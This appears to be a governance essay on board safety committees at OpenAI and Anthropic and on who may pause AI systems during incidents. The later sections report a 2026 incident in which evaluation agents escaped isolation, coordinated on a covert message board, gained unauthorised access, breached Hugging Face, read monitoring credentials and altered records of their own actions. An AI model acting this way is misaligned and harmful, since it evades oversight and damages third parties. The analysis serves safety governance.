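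Dismissing a popular chief executive threatens employees' jobs and shares, while holding back one model for a month usually affects them very little. A board that wants to support a safety officer therefore needs smaller powers that it can use without starting a crisis. It also needs to survive any crisis it does start, because a new board can approve the dismissal of an officer the old one was protecting.

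### Tallarita's argument and the replies to it

Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor whose work Caputo used, wrote in *Harvard Business Review* in December 2023 that AI was testing the limits of corporate governance. He doubted that unusual structures like those of OpenAI and Anthropic could restrain the profit motive for long. Frontier models cost so much to build that developers have to keep raising money, and investors expect a return.

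The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had already described a similar process, which they called "amoral drift". In their account, a buyer who cares only about profit can take over a company that also has moral aims, because no single shareholder feels responsible for selling. The events at OpenAI suggest that staff and business partners can have the same effect without a takeover.

One reply is that an unusual structure gives public officials something to defend. OpenAI at first planned to end its nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the company dropped this plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit are all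 of humanity. An ordinary company would not have to negotiate with such an official to weaken its safety committee.

But OpenAI still got most of what it wanted. The business became a public benefit corporation that can raise money more easily, and the restructuring removed the cap on investors' profits. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and advocates who had opposed the original plan, calls the result a major loss for the public, though it credits the attorneys general with saving the nonprofit's authority over safety. The outcome is roughly what Tallarita would predict, except that the drift stopped earlier than it might have.

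Caputo proposed combining a strong board with protected safety staff, so that each could support the other. The 2023 board had little such support. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the best chance at OpenAI of doing better, because it has the kind of smaller power the old board needed.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) was supposed to check Sam Altman, but he was a member and could influence it when it was formed in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). Bret Taylor, the chair of the full board, led the committee, which could only make recommendations to the other directors.

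In September 2024 OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee became an oversight committee, and Sam Altman was no longer a member. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The committee and the full board could now delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with their safety concerns.

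The agreements of October 2025 made this authority harder to remove. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps the SSC in the nonprofit and lets it require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models", even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit release. The committee can therefore support a safety officer's warning about a risk that the written policy failed to anticipate.

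The memorandum also promises the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, to be set out in a contract between the nonprofit and the company. The SSC's chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives the safety information its directors get. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

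Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), thought the deal was meant to give the committee a "pretty active role". But Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the SSC already had (O'Brien, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, 2025). The agreements still matter because OpenAI could previously have withdrawn those powers on its own. Now neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, and a San Francisco court can settle disputes about it.

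The public still can't read the contract that contains the approval right, so outsiders can't tell which decisions count as "safety and security". That definition could settle many disputes before they begin. A plan to release a model known to be vulnerable to hackers would surely qualify, but a plan to give the safety team's computing power to a product team might not, even though it could do more harm over time. If the company's managers decide which matters reach the SSC, they can avoid its veto by calling a decision commercial.

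OpenAI's recent language leaves unclear how the approval right works in practice. In its November 2026 account of its safeguards, OpenAI said the SSC "may" oversee safety determinations, and the same sentence made review by the Safety Advisory Group sound optional. A committee with a contractual right to approve these decisions should be able to insist on seeing them.

### Two requests for a delay

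Kolter refused in 2025 to tell the Associated Press whether the SSC had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential. The public got an answer only because Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, had sued the company. In May 2026 Kolter testified at the trial that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models many other times by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

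This is the best public evidence that a board committee at an AI developer can slow a release without causing a crisis. The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones, because staff who know the committee will ask for missing data have a reason to collect it earlier.

Kolter didn't say in his testimony which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what changed in the meantime, so we can't judge how much it achieved. A two-day wait for a missing appendix and a two-month wait for better safeguards would both count as delays. His account also fits two explanations. Managers may have accepted the committee's authority completely, or the committee may only have asked for delays that managers could easily accept. To tell which is right, we would need a case where the chief executive badly wanted to refuse a request, and Kolter didn't describe one.

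OpenAI could answer most of these questions without revealing secrets. For each delay, it could publish the month, the length, the kind of risk and whether it added a safeguard. A safety officer considering an appeal to the SSC would then know whether the committee had ever supported anyone in a similar position.

### Overlapping boards and missing staff

When Not For Private Gain published its report in September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board, nine of the ten in all. The other three members of the SSC were therefore also directors of the company whose releases they could stop.

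The rule that directors may consider only the mission reduces this conflict on paper, because it applies to them on both boards. But the same directors also discuss revenue, fundraising and the planned sale of shares to the public. They can't forget in a safety meeting what a delay would cost, and an outsider could rarely prove that they had taken the cost into account. The memorandum requires annual training on the directors' duties to each board, which seems a weak remedy.

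Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. It included D'Angelo because Quora's chatbot service, Poe, is a major OpenAI customer. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, adds that he has personal equity in Cerebras, a chipmaker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. Neither tie shows that he has voted wrongly on the SSC. But Anthropic would not accept an outside reviewer with a financial interest in the company, and a member of the SSC has much more power over a release than a reviewer.

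The lack of staff may be the larger problem. Kolter runs a university department and the other original members have careers elsewhere, so they can't spend weeks reading test results. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to helping the SSC oversee the company. The nonprofit had hired people to make grants and run its operations, but had no chief executive of its own. At the Musk trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

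The SSC may have help that isn't public. Staff may brief its members at length, and OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee would meet its safety and security teams regularly. But those employees depend on the company's executives for their careers, so a committee that hears only from them is in much the same position as the 2023 board.

The nonprofit could solve this problem quickly. Under the memorandum, the company must provide the staff and other resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement between the two. The nonprofit also owns a stake in the company worth close to $200 billion, so it could afford to hire its own analysts. Five experienced people reporting only to the SSC would probably help a safety officer more than any further legal power. If the committee has no such staff, the most likely reason is that the directors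 haven't asked for them.

Public reporting could show whether they have. The memorandum requires OpenAI to report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, but OpenAI had not published the first report by the time Not For Private Gain wrote. The group wanted that report to cover the SSC's budget and staff, how OpenAI tells the SSC about incidents, and how the SSC has used its powers. The memorandum doesn't require any of these details, so OpenAI could meet its obligation with a much vaguer report.

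### Paul Christiano's appointment

OpenAI dealt with one of the critics' complaints that same month. On 9 September its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He can attend the company's board meetings as an observer but can't vote. The memorandum had required that, by late October, a second director serve only the nonprofit.

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. He can probably judge for himself whether a test was any good, so the SSC relies less on the company's explanation.

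In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) subjectively estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, OpenAI doesn't yet deserve much credit for his own committee's delays, because they are unpublished.

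Some people who share Christiano's worries thought he should not have joined OpenAI's board. On LessWrong, one commenter on the *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* argued that the companies had captured the field of AI safety and that by joining one, Christiano was committing himself not to discuss this honestly. The concern is reasonable, since directors have duties of confidentiality and a critic who joins a board may start raising objections only in private. But Christiano criticised OpenAI in the post announcing his appointment. His critics will have a stronger case if he stays silent after a release he would once have condemned.

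He is still a senior adviser at the American government's centre for AI standards, where he will now stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of models. This is the right way to handle the conflict, though the government loses one of its best evaluators for that work. If the original four members of the SSC have all stayed, his appointment means that three of its five members sit on the company's board. Those three could still outvote, by simple majority, the two members who serve only the nonprofit.

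### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic put its check outside the board, in the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which it announced in September 2023 with five trustees. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it choose and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number of seats it controls was designed to grow in stages, from one of five to a majority.

The trustees can't run the company and normally have no vote on a release. They affect a safety officer mainly by choosing directors who might listen to one. This makes the trust slow but also harder to intimidate. Staff can't threaten to resign over trustees appointing a director the way they threatened OpenAI's board.

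The trust has used this power cautiously. It named its first director, the technology executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024 and its second, Reed Hastings of Netflix, a year later. By then two of the original trustees, including Christiano, had left, and for more than a year the trust had only three members. The three had experience running charities, but none was an AI researcher, so they would have needed help to judge whether a director understood the company's models.

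It isn't clear how far a director chosen by the trust could put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told *Time* in 2024 that even these directors have duties to the company's stockholders, and he was confident that Anthropic would never have a crisis like OpenAI's. If he meant that they couldn't stop a profitable but dangerous release, he was probably too pessimistic. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law protects its directors when they balance profit against other interests, as long as their decision is informed, disinterested and not plainly irrational. A director who read the test results and voted to delay a release would have a good defence in court. But OpenAI's directors also needed staff and investors to accept their decision, which no law could have ensured.

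### When the board and the trust must approve a risk report

In 2026 Anthropic gave the trustees a more direct role in its Responsible Scaling Policy. They have powers over outside reviews, and in one situation both they and the board must approve a risk report before Anthropic can rely on it.

That situation arises when the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on its competitors. Suppose Anthropic finds that a new model would give some help to people planning cyberattacks. It could argue that its safeguards reduce the danger to an acceptable level, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) could then approve the report alone. Or it could argue that rival models already give the same help, so one more would make little difference. To rely on the second argument, it would need the approval of both bodies.

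The distinction is sensible because any developer in a race can use the argument about competitors, and if they all do, none of them ever has to stop. An executive who badly wants to release a model also shouldn't be the only person to judge it. But the chief executive and the RSO decide together whether the report is adequate, so they have some control over how much it says about competitors. A report could rely mainly on safeguards that everyone privately considers weak and mention competitors only briefly.

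The trustees could reduce this risk by using their existing power to request a review. They could ask the reviewer whether the report would still justify going ahead if every reference to competitors were deleted. If it wouldn't, the case for going ahead depends on competitors, however the company has worded it.

For ordinary reports, a safety officer who disagrees with the chief executive has no automatic appeal to the board or the trust. An officer who wanted their help would have to go to them before signing, and the policy sets out no procedure for this.

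### Who could change or enforce the arrangements

A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. When it announced the trust, the company called this a failsafe and said the required supermajority would rise as the trustees gained more seats, but it didn't publish the percentages. The arrangement protects the company against trustees who become foolish or corrupt, but it also lets stockholders end the trust if enough of them object to its decisions.

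Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which serves an aim instead of named beneficiaries, so nobody can sue the trustees as a wronged beneficiary. Under the trust's terms, the company can enforce it, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. The company and these stockholders are suited to stopping trustees from damaging Anthropic, but they have much less reason to sue trustees who are too friendly to it.

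OpenAI's arrangement has a better enforcer in California's attorney general. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to losing its sole right to appoint the company's directors. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review such a change. The nonprofit must also give advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, though the memorandum doesn't expressly require the attorney general's approval.

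California has since shown that it is willing to sue OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026 after the breach of Hugging Face, names both the nonprofit and the company as defendants. It relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not on the memorandum, so the suit won't necessarily establish what the SSC can demand. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

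An elected attorney general has political interests and may stop paying attention to OpenAI or leave office. But an AI developer can't dismiss the attorney general or abolish the post. Anthropic could copy this part of OpenAI's arrangement by signing an agreement that lets a public official enforce its trust.

### How the guardians could entrench themselves

Directors and trustees can also capture their positions. They may enjoy the status, the access to secrets or the influence over a famous company, and a chief executive may find it convenient if they are comfortable and ask few questions.

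OpenAI's nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors choose who joins them. Nine of the 11 directors also sit on the company's board, which gives them the majority they need to fill every vacancy, even if the other two, Kolter and Christiano, object. The memorandum sets no term for members of the Safety and Security Committee and no rule on removing them. The directors could therefore keep a lazy member indefinitely or replace a troublesome one at any time, as long as the chair remains someone from outside the company's board.

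Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms. Anthropic chose the first trustees, but trustees now elect their own successors and can re-elect each other. If a simple majority decides, three of five trustees who agree to support one another can stay as long as they like and choose the other two. The short term is then mostly a risk to a trustee who disagrees with the majority. Only the stockholders could break up the group of three, and they would be most likely to try if the group were too strict.

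*How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), by Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, sets out options for a body that would advise or overrule an AI company. It treats the board's members, legal structure, responsibilities, decision-making and resources as separate choices, since a board can have excellent members and still lack the money or authority to act. The choice of members can also go badly. In 2019 Google cancelled its outside AI council about a week after announcing it, when employees objected to one of the people it had picked.

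Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, has clearer rules than either AI developer's body. Members can serve at most three terms of three years each. Meta set up a separate trust with $130 million to fund the board. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a decision about content.

| Body | Who chooses new members | Length of service | Who can act against a bad member |
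|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SSC | The nonprofit's directors | No limit in the memorandum | The nonprofit's directors |
| Anthropic's LTBT | The existing trustees | One year, with re-election allowed | The other trustees, by not re-electing them |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Trustees of a separate trust, after an initial selection involving Meta | Three years, at most three times | The same trustees, for misconduct only |

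The Oversight Board judges posts one at a time and can take weeks over each, and a wrong decision seldom threatens Meta's income. Its rules would face much more pressure at a company deciding whether to release its best model. Its nine-year limit on members' service is also long for AI. Both developers could still adopt the Board's main features with a shorter limit, such as staggered three-year terms that members can renew once.

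The choice of successors is harder to fix. A company will tend to choose agreeable people, and sitting members will tend to choose their friends. A mixed method would make both less likely. For example, the trustees could fill three of five seats and an outside body, such as a national academy of sciences, could fill the other two. OpenAI could let only directors who serve only the nonprofit nominate members of the SSC, but it has two such directors and would first have to appoint more.

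Both developers should disclose any removal publicly and explain it to someone outside the organisation, much as the Basel principles ask banks to disclose a risk officer's removal and discuss the reasons with their supervisor. OpenAI could send its reasons to both attorneys general before the vote, which would give some protection to a member who had just delayed a release. The directors could still easily remove a member who had stopped reading the papers, because they could give that as the reason.

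## Who may stop a system during an incident

Unlike a release decision, the response to an incident usually can't wait for a board committee to meet. An AI agent that has escaped its test environment may do most of its damage before any director hears about it. Someone on duty therefore needs the power to stop the system at once, without asking the chief executive. The responder has to give up that power after the incident, because it would be valuable to anyone who could keep it.

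### How emergency services hand over command

After crews from different agencies struggled to work together during the Californian wildfires of 1970, American fire services developed the incident command system, which puts one person in charge of each emergency. The first qualified responder to arrive takes command, whatever their rank. A more senior officer who arrives later may take over, but only after a briefing on the situation, the plan, the people and equipment available, and what the crews have already done. Everyone then hears who is in charge and from what time.

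The commander works within limits set by the responsible agency, and the commander's authority ends with the incident. A separate safety officer can stop an unsafe act immediately.

At an AI developer, a similar rule would make both kinds of capture harder. A vice president who wanted a test to continue would have to take command openly and answer for the result, instead of pressuring the engineer in charge. The engineer would have little power to bargain with, since someone else would be in charge by the next morning.

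The comparison with firefighters is weakest at the start of an incident, because someone has to recognise the incident before anyone can take command of it. Firefighters can see a fire, but when an AI agent breaks into a computer during a hacking test, the test may appear to be going well.

### Stop-work authority

Hazardous industries let almost anyone stop work when danger first appears. Since 2013, American rules for offshore oil and gas have required operators to give all personnel the authority to stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. Work can resume only when the person with ultimate authority on the facility decides that the danger has passed, and that decision must be recorded in writing.

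Many people can stop the work, but only one can restart it, so a worker who stops it can't demand something in return for permission to resume. A manager who wants to resume has to sign the decision.

A formal right to stop work isn't enough if people are reluctant to use it. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had one in 2010, but nobody used it in time to prevent the explosion that killed 11 of them. Stopping costs money immediately, and the person who stops the work may never be able to prove that continuing would have been dangerous.

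A simple calculation shows why a responder needs protection from blame for false alarms. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is the start of a serious incident that a pause would prevent, *H* the harm from that incident, and *C* the cost of pausing. Pausing is worthwhile if

*p* > *C*/*H*.

If a pause costs $100,000 and the incident would cost $10 million, the responder should pause whenever the chance of the incident is above 1%. When the chance is just above 1%, about 99 of every 100 pauses will turn out to have been unnecessary. If only a tenth of the harm would fall on the company, a manager who counts only that share will want to wait until the chance is above 10%.

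### What OpenAI's responders knew on 27 June

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented test of how an AI developer decides to stop a system during an incident. It happened during ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. The agents being evaluated were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI acknowledges that around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a shared software service as an improvised message board, and saw agents reach the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run "was not required".

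OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. The responders may have thought that agents in a hacking test would naturally behave like hackers, or may not have known what the other team had seen in May. They may also have worried about the consequences of stopping. Nothing public suggests that a manager pressed them or that they gained personally, so the advice isn't evidence of either kind of capture. But outsiders can't rule capture out without a recorded reason.

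Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's own disclosures "strongly suggest that the hack was foreseeable and avoidable". That is easier to see in hindsight, because the responders apparently didn't know on 27 June that agents had gained administrator rights over the service the day before. But they did know that agents meant to be isolated were communicating and moving through the network. A short pause to find out why would have been reasonable even then.

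### The restart on 7 July

Agent activity crashed the service late on 4 July. The next day responders found the unauthorised administrator access, opened a security incident and took the service offline. By 6 July OpenAI had brought a rebuilt version online with the known weaknesses blocked. It resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but when the repairs were made, the information had not reached the people who most needed it. According to OpenAI, its leaders for incident detection and response did not then know that the board existed or understand why it mattered.

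The report doesn't identify who approved the restart or what they had to check first. Agents reached the internet again through a different flaw just after midnight UTC on 8 July, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. Someone who knew about the old board could have allowed the restart only on the condition that the agents were watched closely for a replacement. But Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI wasn't running its monitors of the models' written reasoning on these evaluations.

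The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack.

### The week before OpenAI recognised its own agents

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until a week after the breach.

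OpenAI made the connection because of another alert about unusual activity in its own infrastructure. The tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the active runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which confirmed that some matched those stolen in its own breach. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

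Shutting everything down took even longer. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had stopped all work involving that family of internal models, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version. A responder's power to stop a model is limited if nobody has a complete list of where it is running.

### Who could have stopped the evaluation

On 27 June the on-call staff "advised", which suggests that the decision belonged to someone else. The obvious candidates are the researchers running the evaluation, their managers and the leaders of incident response. OpenAI doesn't say who it was, whether the on-call staff could have stopped the run themselves, or whom they had to tell. Forlini adds that the monitoring systems failed to alert the researchers. So the on-call staff may have lacked the authority to act on a problem that the researchers may not have known about.

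OpenAI's planned remedies also suggest that authority was unclear. The company promised to "clarify decision rights" for pausing activity, isolating systems, notifying those affected and approving a restart. It already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but such a plan can assign teams to an emergency without settling who decides when they disagree.

OpenAI has since clarified that responders who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. If a similar rule had applied on 19 July, the pause would have come by about 12:35, two hours before the agents read the secrets. OpenAI is also working on terminating evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

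Detection also appears to have improved. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a replay of the July incident with the new monitoring in place. The monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In a real incident in September, it flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, and a human started reviewing the alert three minutes later.

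These results are encouraging, though OpenAI ran the replay itself and already knew what the monitors had to find. A replay also can't show what a responder would have done with the alert. On 27 June the alert worked and the responders correctly traced its source, but the run continued.

### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's models had also gained access to other organisations' systems. Not For Private Gain attributes the access to the models being accidentally left outside a sandbox, the sealed environment where such tests should run.

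The pause covered a whole category of work, so nobody had to prove that each test was dangerous. This makes sense when the fault may lie in how a company sets up its tests. The decision was also easier than the one OpenAI's responders faced in June, because by late July everyone in the industry had seen what could go wrong.

Anthropic's policy doesn't expressly authorize its Responsible Scaling Officer to stop a test that is already running. It also doesn't make clear whether an engineer on call at night could order such a stop.

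### Why responders shouldn't be the only investigators

Responders must take part in any investigation, since they know what they saw and which records exist. But they would also be judging their own decisions. A responder who advised against a pause has a reason to describe the warning as unclear, and the executives who resumed the work have a reason to agree. A responder who had kept silent in return for a favour would have an even stronger reason to describe it that way.

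OpenAI did bring in the security firm CrowdStrike, which helped validate key findings, though it was assisting OpenAI's lawyers. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, also spent six days at the company. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice for further questions and data.

METR was unpaid, as usual, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July and could redact any non-public information. METR attested that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were outside the scope, and METR concentrated on how the agents behaved from 7 July onwards, so it didn't examine why staff let the run continue in June or who approved the restart.

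METR acknowledged two other weaknesses. It worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, which affected some of its judgement calls in drafting, though it stood by its conclusions. The records were also too long for people to read, so METR had to delegate much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It couldn't rule out that the model's account was misleading.

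METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, these would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take months and suggested that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. An investigation should also cover people's decisions, because examining the models' training wouldn't explain the advice of 27 June.

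Aviation offers a stronger model, in which the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents independently of the airlines and of the agency that regulates them. Manufacturers and airlines contribute technical knowledge, but the board determines the probable cause. US law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier to separate finding causes from assigning liability.

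AI developers have no equivalent, so lawyers may do this work instead. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). California's lawsuit alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of agents escaping. The state's attorney general called the attack one of "80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The suit could force OpenAI to reveal the reasons for the June advice, but it may also lead responders elsewhere to write less down.

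### When a developer must report an incident

California's Senate Bill 53, the state's frontier AI law, took effect in January 2026 and requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The EU's code of practice sets its own deadlines for signatories to report incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities.

| Rule | Incident | Deadline for the first report |
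|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Any critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53 | One that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery, to a suitable authority |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after learning that the model was involved |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
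| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The code also asks for updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved.

The breach of Hugging Face doesn't clearly fit either set of rules. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue that this clause applies, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception and some agents tampered with records of their own actions. They could also argue that it doesn't, because OpenAI found little evidence that the agents were trying to fool human reviewers instead of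 the automatic scorer.

Under European rules, the breach looks like a serious cybersecurity incident, so the first report would have been due by 25 July. But *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the rules may not cover the internal model OpenAI blames. METR estimated that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on this model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, so their involvement might have brought the breach under the rules.

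Both deadlines start only when the company discovers the incident or its model's involvement. A developer that investigates slowly can therefore report late without missing a deadline. The person who classifies an alert can affect when the deadlines start, so a manager who wanted to avoid a report could press them to call it a routine fault. An automatic record of when each alert arrived, and who saw it, would make a delay or misclassification harder to hide.

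SB 53 could also make a responder's authority enforceable. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. OpenAI covers incident response in its Frontier Governance Framework. If a framework gives a named post the power to stop a model, an executive who overrides that post risks breaking the law as well as company policy. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is a small sum for a leading developer, but the risk of a penalty still gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

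### Whistleblowers under SB 53

The act protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Most responders and safety officers would probably qualify, but outside evaluators would not, because they are not employees. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

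Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to officers and directors, excluding any officer or director accused in the report. An employee who sues over being punished must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

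These protections against management are useful but have gaps. The law doesn't list outside evaluators among the people an employee may safely tell, which matters given OpenAI's disputed dismissal of staff who had communicated with such evaluators. A responder who disagreed with the advice of 27 June might also have struggled to show that a message board posed a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law covers other suspected legal violations, but not every bad safety decision. Monthly updates are also little help to someone who wants a test stopped immediately.

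### A mandate for a duty officer

A developer could give the power to stop a system to a duty officer, a trained responder who holds it for one shift at a time. The officer's mandate should start with observable triggers, because people can argue for hours about what an agent was trying to do. Suitable triggers would include an agent gaining access it wasn't given, communicating with agents from which it should be isolated, or interfering with monitoring. A serious alert that nobody can explain within 30 minutes should also count.

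When one of these triggers occurs, the duty officer needs no permission to pause the run or any other training, test or internal use that could share the fault. The officer shouldn't be able to delete a model, erase logs or approve a release, since none of these is needed to contain the danger. The officer must preserve the evidence and tell the safety officer within an hour. Any other employee who sees a trigger may pause a single run until the duty officer has looked at it.

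The duty officer should hold command for no more than 24 hours, then hand it to the safety officer with a written briefing. The pause should continue until someone approves a restart. If it expired with the shift, a manager could avoid needing approval by waiting for the shift to end.

Restarting should require two signatures, from the safety officer and from an executive who doesn't run the project. The duty officer would have no say in the restart, so they couldn't delay it in exchange for favours. The signatories would have to record what went wrong, what has changed and who will watch the first day of the new run. If they disagree for more than three days, a board committee should decide, with the system still paused.

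The record should cover every pause and every decision not to stop. Each entry needs only the time, the facts known, the decision and the reason, and should take five minutes to write. The duty officer shouldn't be able to edit entries afterwards. Within a day, the board committee should receive every entry that involves a trigger, and someone who wasn't on duty should reread a sample of entries each month. The developer also has to promise not to penalise a responder for an honest pause that proves unnecessary.

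Under this mandate, the message board would have triggered a pause on 27 June, and the leaders of incident response would have read about it the same day. The breach might still have happened. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it knew about, so two careful signatories might have approved a restart in good faith, but the agents escaped through a different weakness. Still, someone watching the first day of the new run would have had a good chance of noticing when agents reached the internet, three days before they broke into Hugging Face.

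The main practical problem is the number of alerts. Agents often probe the limits of their environment, and a duty officer who paused for every alert would soon face pressure to stop pausing. Narrow pauses would help, and so would automatic pauses in the clearest cases. But somebody has to set the threshold for an automatic pause, and a manager who can't influence the officer may try to raise it instead. Any change to the threshold should therefore need the same two signatures as a restart.
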